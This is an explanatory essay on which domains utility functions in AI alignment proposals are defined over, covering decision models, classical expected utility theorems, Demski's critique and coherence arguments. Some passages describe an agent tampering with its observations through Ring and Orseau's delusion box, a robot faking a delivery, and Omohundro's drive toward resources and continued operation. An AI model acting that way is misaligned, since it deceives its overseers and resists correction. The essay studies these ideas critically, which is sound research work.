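# Which alignment proposals depend on utilities over complete world states

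## What a utility function can be about

In decision theory, a utility function is a rule that assigns a number to each of a set of possible outcomes, with higher numbers for outcomes that an agent wants more. An agent is anything that chooses: a person, a company, a robot, a program. The numbers need not measure pleasure or welfare. In Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* they stand for everything that motivates the agent, cravings and moral commitments alike. Since agents seldom know exactly what their actions will bring about, the theory has them compare averages. The expected utility of an action a is the utility of each possible outcome o, multiplied by the probability of that outcome given the action, and added up:

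EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

A rational agent, on the standard account, takes an action for which this sum is highest.

AI safety researchers borrowed this apparatus, and often describe a system as maximising a function U(s), where s is a "state of the world". The phrase doesn't specify the domain, which is the set of things to which the function assigns numbers. A state could be a description of everything there is, a few facts inside a computer model, or the input from a camera. A safety proposal, or an argument that a system would be dangerous, may work for one of these domains and fail for another. One can test this by restating the proposal or argument with a different domain and checking whether its conclusion still follows.

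### Decision models

The letter s comes from the Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard model of repeated choice. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, build it from four parts: a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of landing in s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a) that gives the expected immediate payoff. The agent looks for a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state, with the largest expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Under a policy π, the value of being in state s is

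V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′)

which is this step's reward plus the discounted average value of wherever the agent lands next. So a reward is a payment per step, and the discounted sum of rewards plays the part of a utility for the whole run.

An MDP has the Markov property, meaning that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action. It also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, drops this assumption. After each action, the agent receives an observation whose probability depends on the action and the resulting state. The agent uses these observations to maintain a belief state, which is a probability distribution over S.

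Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the updating with a corridor of four cells. The third is the goal, and the other three look alike. Attempts to move east succeed nine times in ten. An agent begins with probability 1/3 on each ordinary cell, tries to move east, and does not see the goal. Its belief becomes 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 for the first, second and fourth cells. If it tries again and still does not see the goal, the probability of the fourth cell rises to 0.74. The belief state holds all the information about the current state that past actions and observations can provide, so remembering more of that history would not earn the agent any more reward.

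### A robot, a cup and a vase

Suppose a robot with a shutdown button must fetch a cup from a room that also contains a vase. Three yes/no facts describe the situation, namely whether the cup has been delivered, whether the vase is intact, and whether the shutdown button is connected, so there are eight possible states. The robot's camera shows the cup and the button but not the vase, so there are only four different pictures, and each fits two states.

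Suppose the robot can take a short route or a long one. The short route always delivers the cup but knocks over the vase with probability 0.2. The long route leaves the vase intact and delivers the cup with probability 0.9. If the utility is 1 for a delivered cup and 0 otherwise, the short route has the higher expected utility, 1 versus 0.9. If an intact vase adds another 1, the long route has the higher expected utility, 1.9 versus 1.8. The camera shows the same picture after a delivery whether or not the vase survived.

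Adding a fourth fact, whether the robot has irreversibly moved a certain grain of dust, brings the total to 16 states, even though nobody cares about the grain and the camera does not show it. Each further yes/no fact doubles the number, so 300 facts give about 2 × 10^90 states. The number of states also grows quickly in much simpler problems. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) describes an office robot that fetches coffee and mail and tidies a lab. Its world has six features, two with five values each and four with two, which give 400 states without including details such as the furniture.

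### The possible domains

| Domain | One item in it | In the robot's world |
|---|---|---|
| Complete world states | A description that leaves no fact open at a given time | Cup, vase, button and dust, plus every atom in the room and outside it |
| World histories | A complete description of the world at all times, past and future | The same for every moment, including whether someone broke the vase and replaced it |
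| Model states | A summary sufficient to predict what follows in a given model | One of the 8 (or 16) combinations |
| Observation histories | Everything the agent has observed, without its actions | The sequence of camera pictures |
| Action-observation histories | The agent's actions and observations together | The pictures and the motor commands |
| Features | One measured property of a state, or several | Vase intact: yes or no |
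| Events | A partial description that may be true or false, also called a proposition | "The cup is delivered" |

Complete world states are the most demanding option. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski describes and rejects the view behind them: each world is one physical configuration of the universe, and utility is a function of that configuration. If the universe consists of quarks and the agent wants beauty, the function must detect beauty from the arrangement of quarks. World histories add the past and the future, so utility can depend on whether someone kept a promise or swapped a vase for a replica. They are also very permissive. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that whatever an agent does, some utility function ranks the resulting history above all others.

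Observation histories look more practical because the agent already has them, but the agent can also tamper with them. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) discusses Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its observations before they reach it. Ring and Orseau argue that several common types of agent, including those that maximise an observed reward, would choose to use it. The cup robot could do the same by taping a photograph of a delivered cup over its lens.

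Hibbard's remedy is to have the agent learn a model of its environment and to compute utility from the model's internal states. His illustration is his dogs: they are out of sight, he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he wants them to be happy, which is not at all the same as wanting to see happy dogs. Formally, the utility of a history h is an average over the internal state histories z that the model might have gone through:

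u(h) = Σ P(z | h) × u(h, z)

In the cup world, a successful trip by the short route is worth 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 if the vase counts, although the robot never sees the vase. The formula needs the agent's actions as well as its observations. If the robot's record held only pictures, it could not tell a delivery from a photograph of one. If it also remembers taping up the photograph, it can assign the delivery a low probability. This is a good reason to distinguish observation histories from action-observation histories, which many discussions treat as the same.

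Some work defines utility over action-observation histories. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a general agent that no computer can run, from rewards to a wide class of utility functions over whole histories, without assuming the Markov property. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history and then stop, which can be read as a chance that the agent dies. On that reading, the utility function must also assign values to histories that end. In one example, a safe action earns 1 per step, and a risky action is equally likely to earn 2 or end the history. If the first step has weight one half, each later step has half the weight of the one before, and nothing counts after the end, then always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. Assigning zero after death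 is a choice, and if rewards are negative, it makes dying attractive.

Features are less detailed than complete worlds. In Schwarz's textbook, a "concern" is a proposition that settles everything an agent ultimately cares about. An agent who wants only to be free of pain and to be admired has four concerns, and the book gives them utilities of 5 (admired and free of pain), 1 (admired but in pain), 0 (neither admired nor in pain) and −5 (in pain and not admired). These four numbers are enough, however large the universe is. Events are even more flexible, and some theories assign utility to them directly, without relying on complete worlds.

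### Why the letter s misleads

In a decision model, the state s was meant to be a useful description, never a complete world state. Warren Powell remarks in *State variables* that the literature on reinforcement learning (training agents by reward) inherited the habit of not defining "state" from work on MDPs. Boutilier and colleagues do define it, as a description of the system at a point in time, and note that it commonly captures whatever is relevant to the agent's decisions. The control theorist Hans Witsenhausen, whom Dimitri Bertsekas quotes with approval in the mailing-list thread *What is a state variable?* (2021), asked for a summary of past data that is known to someone and sufficient for some purpose.

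A state in a reinforcement learning model can describe very little of the world. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The robot earns 1 for each can and −3 whenever someone has to rescue it with a flat battery. The model has two states, high charge and low charge, and neither describes the cans, though the reward depends mostly on them. The same chapter allows a state to include an agent's uncertainty about where an object is. Writers on AI safety, however, often use "state" to mean the state of the world itself. *Utility versus Reward function* starts from the usual contrast, in which a reward function takes past actions and observations and a utility function takes "states of the world".

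None of this would matter much if theorems about s used only the definition of a summary. Many use more.

One such property is full observability. Modeling the 8 combinations as an MDP assumes that the robot sees the vase. Without this assumption, one can still get a fully observed model by treating each belief state as a state, because the robot knows its own beliefs. But s then describes the robot's information about the room, so a theorem about reaching good states is now about reaching good beliefs.

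Another is that s alone is enough to predict the future. Boutilier and colleagues stress that the Markov property belongs to a model and not to the system it describes. A model that needs the last few states to make predictions can always be expanded into one that needs only the present state. Suppose someone describes the cup world by the cup and the vase alone. What happens when the owner presses the shutdown button would then depend on whether the robot disconnected it earlier, which the description leaves out. The two features can therefore be enough to define a utility but not enough to serve as a model state.

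The easiest property to overlook is how many utilities can be chosen independently. Some theorems consider every possible assignment of numbers to states, so with 16 states there are 16 numbers to choose. If the utility depends only on the cup and the vase, there are four, because states with the same cup and vase conditions must share a number. Belief states are restricted differently. The reward for a belief is the average of the rewards for the states it covers, weighted by probability, so a fifty-fifty belief between two states must have a reward halfway between theirs.

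Histories raise the same issue. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) start from preferences over action-observation histories and ask when a sum of per-step rewards can express them. They need one condition beyond the usual axioms of rational preference: putting the same first step before two futures may shrink the difference in utility between them, by a factor that depends on the step, but may never reverse it. If an owner wants the robot to alternate between two routes, the owner's preferences violate this condition, because today's better route depends on yesterday's. The owner can fix this by adding yesterday's route to the state, which changes the utility function's domain again.

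### Three questions

For any proposal or argument written with U(s), it helps to ask what the utility function scores, who must be able to observe what it scores, and whether the possible descriptions must be listed in advance. For example, a utility function might give 1 for a delivered cup and 1 for an intact vase.

It scores two features. One can write it as a table with 16 entries, but the button and the dust never change a number.

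Whether anyone has to observe the vase depends on how the robot gets its goal. A robot that plans with a model needs only a probability that the vase survives. Boutilier and colleagues likewise distinguish an evaluation of the agent, which generally depends on the states and actions that really occurred, from the agent's policy, which can use only what the agent has observed. If the robot instead learns from rewards, a person or sensor has to observe the vase before the reward can reflect it. Bowling and colleagues allow for a designer who observes more than the agent, and here that could be an owner standing in the room. If the owner has only the camera pictures, the reward can depend on the cup but not the vase, and a robot that maximises it takes the short route.

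The list need not be fixed. An engineer who can specify cups and vases can write this utility without knowing what else is in the room. Hibbard distinguishes three situations. In chess, the designer knows the environment completely and can write the utility over a finished model. In the physical world, the designer has partial knowledge and can supply specifications, such as images or descriptions, for the agent to match against structures in the model it learns. This can fail, because the learned model may contain nothing that matches. With no prior knowledge, the designer cannot define this kind of utility.

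Other proposals for the same robot differ in whether they need utilities over complete states. A penalty of one point for every fact the robot changes requires scoring complete states, and it penalizes a change to the grain of dust as much as a change to the vase. A rule that the owner switches the robot off when the vase breaks depends only on whether the vase is broken, so it doesn't need complete states, but it fails if the owner cannot see the vase.

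A claim about "most utility functions over the states" requires a fixed list of states, which is the third demand. Suppose one action leads to a single final state and another lets the robot choose among three. If each state's utility is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, the best of the four states is among the second action's three with probability 3/4. Now suppose the robot can also decide, after the first action only, whether to move the grain of dust, and we count the two results as separate states even though no one in the room would notice the difference. The probability drops to 3/5.

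Alex Turner, who works on theorems of this sort, answers a similar objection in *MDPs are not subjective*. The objection imagines an agent that records each of its actions in a blog that no one reads. If the blog's text is part of the state, the agent's possible paths form a tree with the same number of branches everywhere, and every state scores the same on a measure of how many options it leaves open. Turner replies that we can't add such details at will, because the way a trained system encodes its inputs and actions determines what its states are. For Pac-Man, with the game screen as input, a "game over" screen is one state, not a million. This is a fair answer for a system whose fixed input shows it everything relevant. But it also means that the theorem, applied this way, is about utilities assigned to screens, and any conclusion about utilities over the world needs a separate argument.

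## Whether expected utility theory needs complete worlds

The formula for expected utility starts with probabilities and utilities and derives which action an agent should prefer. The classical theorems behind it work in the opposite direction. They assume that an agent's preferences obey certain axioms and prove that some utility function reproduces those preferences. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, calls the first direction naive and the second orthodox. On the orthodox view, utilities are only a mathematical summary of preferences. A designer who writes down U(s) for a robot is working in the naive direction, so no theorem requires U to have a particular domain. But the theorems do show what preferences must be about to guarantee that a utility function exists, and the three classical versions differ on this.

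### Outcomes and lotteries

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took two things as given: a set of outcomes, and lotteries that yield those outcomes with known probabilities. In the version of their theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), any finite set of outcomes will do. The agent's preferences between lotteries must meet four conditions:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
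- Transitivity: its preferences do not run in a circle, which would let a trader take its money in a series of exchanges (a "money pump").
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, never reverses the preference between them.

An agent that meets all four axioms ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function on the outcomes, and that function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4. We can assign these utilities without describing the rest of the world.

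The outcomes can still be too coarse. If the only outcomes for the cup-fetching robot are "delivered" and "not delivered", the short route delivers the cup for certain and the long route delivers it with probability 0.9. An owner who wants the cup but prefers the long route because it spares the vase then appears to prefer the worse lottery, and no utility function on these two outcomes fits. Adding the vase to the outcomes solves the problem, while adding the grain of dust makes no difference. So the outcomes must include everything the agent cares about, and the modeller has to find out what that is because the theorem doesn't specify it.

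### Savage's small worlds

Most agents don't know the probabilities they face. In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), the statistician Leonard Savage derived probabilities and utilities together from preferences. He took as given a set of states, which the agent is uncertain about and cannot control, and a set of consequences, which are whatever may happen to the agent. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state.

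In Savage's example, a cook making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, still in its shell, that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Breaking it into the bowl gives a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and no omelette if it is rotten. Breaking it into the saucer gives a six-egg or a five-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash. Two states are enough here: the egg is good, or it is rotten. If the cook isn't sure whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette, Savage splits the two states into four.

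Savage defines a state as "a description of the world, leaving no relevant aspect undescribed", so a state has to cover only what is relevant. By "the world" he means the object that the person is concerned about, which may be one egg. If it is the single brown egg in a dozen, there are two states, good and rotten. If it is the whole dozen, there are 2^12 = 4,096 states, and "the brown egg is rotten" covers 2,048 of them. A state of a small world is therefore an event in a larger one. Savage considers always using the largest world, the entire history of the universe, which the literature calls the "grand world". He objects that this description is vague, and doubts that anyone could make it precise without losing its universality.

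He also has a practical objection. In his theory an agent chooses once, picking a single policy that covers every contingency, which he calls the "Look before you leap" principle. He writes that applying it to a whole life is "utterly ridiculous" because no person could do it, and that people can't even plan a picnic or play a game of chess this way. So he confines the theory to small worlds, and admits that he can't state general criteria for choosing them.

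Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, connects this restriction to the fact that the axioms require only that an agent's decisions be consistent with each other. Savage revised his answers to a pair of choices between lotteries until they were consistent, after the economist Maurice Allais showed him that they were not. Binmore thinks an agent must make such revisions before the axioms apply, and can complete them only in a world small enough to examine every contingency beforehand. He argues that in science, nobody can even guess which state spaces will seem reasonable later. An agent surprised by a contingency it never examined may have good reason to think again instead of mechanically updating its old probabilities.

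Even in a small world, including the relevant detail in consequences creates a problem for Savage's theory. One of his axioms requires the ranking of consequences to be the same in every state. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone enjoys lemonade more on hot days, so "I drink lemonade this weekend" is too coarse and the consequence has to be "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather". But Savage also requires preferences over every function from states to consequences, including an impossible one that yields lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold.

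*A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2018) finds the same difficulty in Savage's omelette example. Savage's proof relies on constant acts, which give the same consequence in every state, so the cook must be able to evaluate an act that makes a good six-egg omelette from five good eggs and a rotten one. The paper proves that two constant acts of unequal value are enough if one needs utilities only for acts with finitely many consequences.

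Constant acts are a strong reason not to treat the consequences in Savage's theory as complete worlds. A constant act has the same consequence in every state. If a consequence described everything, it would include which state had occurred, so it could follow without contradiction only in that state. Constant acts would therefore be impossible if there were two or more states.

Savage's theorem needs infinitely many states because his axioms imply that some events have arbitrarily small probability. The eight states of the cup world are therefore too few. The usual remedy is to include the results of repeated imaginary coin tosses in each state. This makes the descriptions longer, but they still don't describe the room completely.

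### Desirability without worlds

The third theory, devised by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and given axioms by the mathematician Ethan Bolker, doesn't distinguish states from consequences. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, motivates this with one of Savage's examples of a consequence, a refreshing swim with friends. The value of the swim depends on how likely the swimmer is to get cramp, and the value of swimming with cramp depends in turn on how likely the swimmer is to drown. The theory doesn't require this regress to stop, though Broome grants that complete possible worlds are a plausible place for it to stop.

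They take as given only propositions, or events, and preferences among them. "It rains", "the cup is delivered" and "I take the short route" are all objects of the same kind, and each has both a probability and a desirability. If an event A can come about in several mutually exclusive ways A₁, A₂ and so on, its desirability is their average, weighted by how likely each is given A:

Des(A) = Σ P(Aᵢ | A) × Des(Aᵢ)

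Suppose the robot's owner thinks that the cup will arrive with the vase intact with probability 0.6, and gives this a desirability of 10. The cup arrives with the vase broken with probability 0.2, which has a desirability of 2. In the remaining cases the cup never arrives, and these do not enter the calculation. The desirability of "the cup is delivered" is

(0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 2) / (0.6 + 0.2) = 6.4 / 0.8 = 8

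Neither of the two parts is a complete world. The coffee in the cup may be hot or cold, and a broken vase may or may not be mendable. The owner can split each part again:

| The cup is delivered and ... | Probability | Desirability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| the vase is intact, the coffee hot | 0.45 | 11 | 4.95 |
| the vase is intact, the coffee cold | 0.15 | 7 | 1.05 |
| the vase is broken but mendable | 0.05 | 5 | 0.25 |
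| the vase is broken beyond repair | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 |

The first two rows still average 10, the last two still average 2, and all four together still average 6.4 / 0.8 = 8. The owner could split the first row by whether the robot moved the grain of dust, with a desirability of 11 either way, and then split those parts by the result of a coin toss in another city. The calculation never needs a final description that settles everything. The owner can also stop at the first split, or assign 8 to "the cup is delivered", as long as the numbers would be consistent if someone asked for more detail.

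Two of Bolker's axioms are peculiar to this theory. The averaging axiom says that if A is better than B and the two can't both be true, then "A or B" lies strictly between them. The impartiality axiom concerns a test of whether two equally desirable events are equally probable. One joins each event by "or" to a third event that is better or worse, and checks whether the two combinations are equally desirable. The axiom requires the test to give the same result whichever third event one uses. Jeffrey defended it by saying, "The axiom is there because we need it". With completeness, transitivity and a form of continuity, these axioms guarantee that some probability function and some desirability function together reproduce the agent's preferences.

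One attraction of this theory is that the agent never has to rank impossible gambles. In the other two theories, the agent may have to imagine that a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather. In this one, every event keeps the probability the agent gives it.

### What the event-based theory costs

Bolker's theorem assumes that every possible event splits into smaller ones. Broome describes propositions as sets of possible worlds, but a set containing just one world can't be split, so it is not among the events that the agent ranks. Bolker's version of the theory therefore excludes utilities for complete worlds. The averaging rule works in a finite model, and only the theorem requires endless splitting. That requirement is not very demanding, since one can always split events further by adding another coin toss.

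A more serious cost is that preferences determine the numbers less tightly. In the other theories, two utility functions for the same preferences differ only in their zero and unit. Here U can become

U′ = (aU + b) / (cU + d)

within certain limits on the constants, and the probabilities change with it. For example, an owner gives a delivery a desirability of 1 and a failure −1, and thinks them equally likely, so the average is 0. Take a = 1, b = 0, c = 1/2 and d = 1. The transformation multiplies each probability by 1 + U/2 and divides each desirability by the same amount. A delivery now has probability 0.75 and desirability 2/3, and a failure has probability 0.25 and desirability −2. The average is still 0, and every event keeps its place in the ranking. So the owner's preferences alone do not reveal whether the owner considers delivery as likely as failure or three times as likely.

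The ambiguity disappears if desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower bound. The philosopher James Joyce, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, would add axioms about which events the agent considers more probable. The problem arises for anyone who tries to infer a person's goals from preferences alone, but not for a designer who gives a robot its probabilities directly.

The theory also treats the agent's own acts as events, so the agent assigns probabilities to what it will do and assesses its options almost as an onlooker would. This matters when an act is evidence for something it doesn't cause. Broome uses a game between twins who think alike. Each gets 5 if both act nice and 1 if both act nasty. If only one acts nasty, that twin gets 7 and the other gets 0. Suppose one twin expects the other to make the same choice with probability 0.9. Jeffrey's rule gives acting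 nice a desirability of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and acting nasty 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. Yet acting nasty gets a twin more whatever the other does, and Broome says most people think a self-interested player should do it.

Broome responds by using the theory for valuation but not for decisions. Learning that one was going to act nice would be good news, and the theory correctly counts it as such. But a robot has to make decisions, so a designer who puts utilities on events must still settle how the robot should use them to choose, which is a problem that has nothing to do with complete worlds.

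### The case against reductive utility

So none of the three theories requires utilities over complete world states. The belief that rational agents have such utilities comes from elsewhere. Abram Demski calls this belief "reductive utility" in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. It has three tenets: worlds are physical configurations of the universe, utility is a function of worlds, and this function is computable, meaning that a program given the facts about a world could work out its utility to any desired accuracy and then stop. Demski acknowledges that he may be attacking a straw man, since he doesn't recall anyone setting out this view in writing. But Ben Pace, in a favourable review printed under the post, reports having held it.

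The second tenet excludes uncertainty about value that would remain once all the facts about the world were known. The third excludes more than it seems to, because a program that stops has read only finitely many facts, so the unread facts together can make only a negligible difference to the utility.

In Demski's counterexample, pushing a button on any day is worth 10 and never pushing it is worth −10, with no penalty for delay. One can write each possible world as an infinite string of digits, with a 0 for each day without a push and a 1 for the day of the push. A program can search for the 1 and output 10 when it finds it. If nobody ever pushes the button, the search never ends, because no finite number of zeros shows that a 1 will not come later. The preference is easy to understand, but the utility function is not computable, so reductive utility excludes it.

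An agent that evaluates events needs only a probability that it will push the button at some point. Suppose it starts with probability 1/2 that it never pushes, 1/4 that it pushes on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. The probability that it eventually pushes is 1/2, so the value of its prospects is 0. After one day without a push, the probability is 1/3 and the value is about −3.3. After three days, the probability is 1/9 and the value is about −7.8. The agent can make each update with a line of arithmetic, even though nobody could compute the utility of every complete world. An agent with these numbers would push the button at once, because pushing is worth 10 for certain.

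Demski would go further and drop the utility function altogether. His proposal builds on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that no one has yet proved or disproved. Its central requirement is that no easily computed betting strategy can exploit the agent's estimates indefinitely. The agent would keep estimating utility as it does other uncertain quantities, without needing an underlying function defined on worlds or anything else. This doesn't make the agent reliable. If delay has some real benefit, the agent could put off pressing the button forever while coherently believing that it would soon press it. Demski considers this an alignment problem and leaves it open.

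### Replies to Demski

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, wrote the most detailed reply, a critical review under the same post. Kosoy agrees that an agent's preferences should not depend on whether it starts out with the right physics, but argues that the event-based theory offers "only some hint of a solution" because it takes the events for granted. A full solution would specify the language in which the agent forms propositions and how their desirabilities change with observation, then prove something useful about the result. This objection seems right. With events, a designer doesn't have to list complete worlds, but if the robot's concepts change as it learns, the theory doesn't determine which new event corresponds to the old "the vase is intact".

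Kosoy also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, and doubts that events make them easy to handle. In a variant of the button story, someone picks a computer program at random, by tossing coins for its digits, and the button is pushed on day n if and only if the program halts after n steps. This process is easy to simulate day by day, but the probability that the button is ever pushed is Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute to arbitrary accuracy. The desirability of the whole situation is 20 times this probability, minus 10, so it is also uncomputable. Demski's example works because its probabilities follow a simple formula. Together, the two examples show that moving to events sometimes removes the difficulty, but not how often.

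Kosoy's last point is that one can keep a utility function and still solve the problem of ontology, which is the question of what kinds of things the function is about. Kosoy's own infra-Bayesian physicalism is meant to do this. Infra-Bayesian agents replace a single probability distribution with a set of them, and judge a policy by its worst expected utility over the set. In the physicalist version, hypotheses are about the universe and which computations take place in it, and utility depends on the computations. An agent could then replace particles with fields in its physics without redefining its goals. The main caveat, as Kosoy says, is a "monotonicity principle", which roughly means that the agent can't prefer that a computation not take place. This fits poorly with the view that some experiences are worse than nothing.

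In a later comment, Demski separates three claims that the post had combined: one can define beliefs on events, one can define utilities on events, and uncomputable utility functions look less strange if one does. He adds that the computability tenet made the opposing view more extreme than necessary. Kosoy's objections mostly concern the third claim and how to turn the first two into a working agent. They don't show that expected utility theory needs complete worlds, and infra-Bayesian physicalism does not score physical configurations.

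### Utilities over whole histories

Wyeth and Hutter keep a utility function for their extended version of AIXI, but its domain is action-observation histories. Because these may be infinitely long, the distant future is a problem again, which they solve by requiring the utility function to be continuous. As n grows, the lowest and highest utilities among all histories that share the same first n steps must converge on the same number. The utility function in Demski's button example is not continuous, because however many days have passed without a push, some continuations are worth 10 and one is worth −10.

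Wyeth and Hutter give a similar example, in which an agent earns 1 − 1/t if it first acts at time t, and nothing if it never acts. Acting one step later always earns more, so there is no best policy. They show that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous. A sum of bounded rewards is continuous if the discount weights have a finite total, because the rewards after step n then count for less and less as n grows. Continuity is not necessary, since Demski's button has a best policy (push it now) without it.

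Their other theorems concern the hypotheses that stop predicting partway through a history. The first shows that each such hypothesis fits exactly one probability distribution over finite and infinite histories together, which supports reading the missing probability as a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating it instead as the agent's total ignorance of how the history continues. The Choquet integral then gives the lowest expected utility over all the ways of filling in the missing part, which is the same kind of pessimism as in Kosoy's theory.

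A second theorem shows that the two readings give the same value if rewards are never negative and zero is a possible reward, because the worst continuation then gives zero reward, as death does. Otherwise, the two readings can lead to different actions. In the earlier choice between a safe 1 per step and a risky 2, the death reading values playing safe at 1 and always taking the risk at 2/3, so the agent should play safe. On the ignorance reading, even the worst continuation gives 1 per step, the smallest reward in this environment. Always taking the risk is then worth 4/3, so the agent should take it.

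The ignorance reading also has a computational advantage. If a program can approximate both a continuous, non-negative utility function and the agent's hypotheses from below, it can also approximate the value of the best policy from below. On the death reading, this approximation can fail when some rewards are negative.

These histories are complete records only of what the agent did and observed. The agent's possible actions and observations determine the full set of possible histories in advance, so the theorems don't require a description of the physical world. Whether a vase is intact can affect the utility only through evidence in the record.

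## Arguments from money pumps and coherence

Some writers on AI safety use theorems such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's to predict how advanced AI will behave. Their argument has four steps:

1. If no utility function fits an agent's choices, some series of choices will leave the agent worse off by its own standards.
2. A sufficiently capable agent avoids such losses.
3. A sufficiently capable agent will therefore look as if it maximises expected utility.
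4. Such an agent pursues goals in the world, and will seek resources and continued operation as means to them.

Steve Omohundro's *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) contains an early version of step 1. Omohundro argues that an agent that does not act like an expected utility maximiser can be exploited, which he defines as losing resources with no compensating benefit "according to its own values".

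Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) defends the first three steps in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He grants that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, but argues that a powerful AI will look to people as if it has consistent preferences if they cannot catch it defeating its own purposes. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* adds that people should not expect to catch it, because whatever process made the AI so capable would also have removed the self-defeating behaviour they could notice.

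### A three-city pump

Omohundro gives the example of an agent that wastes time and money on taxi rides because its preferences among three cities are circular. Richard Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, prices each ride at $50. Suppose the agent starts in San Francisco with $1,000 and will always pay that price to go from San Francisco to San Jose, from San Jose to Berkeley, and from Berkeley to San Francisco. After three rides it is back in San Francisco with $850. After twenty rides it is in Berkeley with no money and can't afford the ride to San Francisco, where it would rather be.

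If the agent also wants money, no utility function over cities and money fits these choices. Paying for the first three rides would imply

U(San Francisco, $1,000) ≤ U(San Jose, $950) ≤ U(Berkeley, $900) ≤ U(San Francisco, $850)

so $850 in San Francisco would be at least as good as $1,000 in San Francisco. By staying put, the agent would have ended in the same place with $150 more. Yudkowsky calls behaviour like this a dominated strategy, because another available strategy does strictly better.

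Coherence arguments don't require an agent to value money for its own sake. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator, Robert, who has $100 million to spend and cares only about how many lives he saves. If Robert pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one child, but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could have saved more lives by buying the machine instead. To avoid such mistakes, he must act as if a life had a consistent price. But this depends on Yudkowsky's stipulation that Robert cares only about the number of lives saved. If Robert also cared about keeping a promise to the child's parents, he might still prefer the transplant.

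### What counts as the same place

The circling agent has wasted $150 only if the rides were worth nothing to it. Katja Grace (2021) notes in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that an airline could boast of having money-pumped its passengers, but the passengers would not be worried. People who fly home from a holiday end up where they started with less money, and most of them don't regret it.

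Whether a utility function fits the circling therefore depends on what an outcome records:

| An outcome records | Does the agent return to the same outcome? | Does some utility function fit? |
|---|---|---|
| The city | Yes | Yes, if the agent is indifferent between the cities |
| The city and the money | To the same city, but with $150 less | No, if the agent wants money |
| The city, the money and the date | No | Yes, because the best city can change from day to day |
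| The complete world state | No, because the agent has new memories | Yes |
| The world history | No | Yes, because histories that contain the circle can score highest |

The argument gets stronger as descriptions become coarser, up to a point. The descriptions must be coarse enough that the agent can return to the same city, but still record what it lost on the way.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known objection to the argument by using histories. For any policy, he defines a utility function over histories and actions:

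U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would choose action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows the policy earns 1 at every step, which is the maximum. If histories can end, the function must also give 0 at every step after the first departure from the policy. Suppose a robot's policy is to work for two steps and switch itself off at the third. Following the policy earns 3. Without the added rule, a robot that skips the shutdown and then obeys the policy for ten more steps would earn 2 + 0 + 10 = 12. The rule reduces that total to 2.

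With this correction, some utility function fits any behaviour, including that of a robot that only twitches. So step 3 is true but doesn't limit what the agent will do, and step 4 doesn't follow from it. Shah adds that in a world without chance, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require little more than a consistent ranking of outcomes. It would be very surprising if danger to humanity followed from that alone.

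One repair is to allow only utilities over world states. Ngo considers a version in which each state has a fixed value and the agent always takes the action with the highest expected total value from then on. He points out that no theorem requires utilities to take this form, and that requiring it would exclude some reasonable goals. For example, someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. In any given year, there may be no record of whether anyone read it earlier, so no single state is enough to determine whether the author has succeeded.

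The repair also fails if the states are complete. The agent that returns to San Francisco is older and remembers the trip, so it never returns to the same state, and its choices can never reveal a circular preference. People ignore such details in ordinary life. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts it a second later, Ngo would call this incoherent, even though accepting the second offer leads to a state in which the person also remembers refusing the first. But the axioms don't determine which details to ignore.

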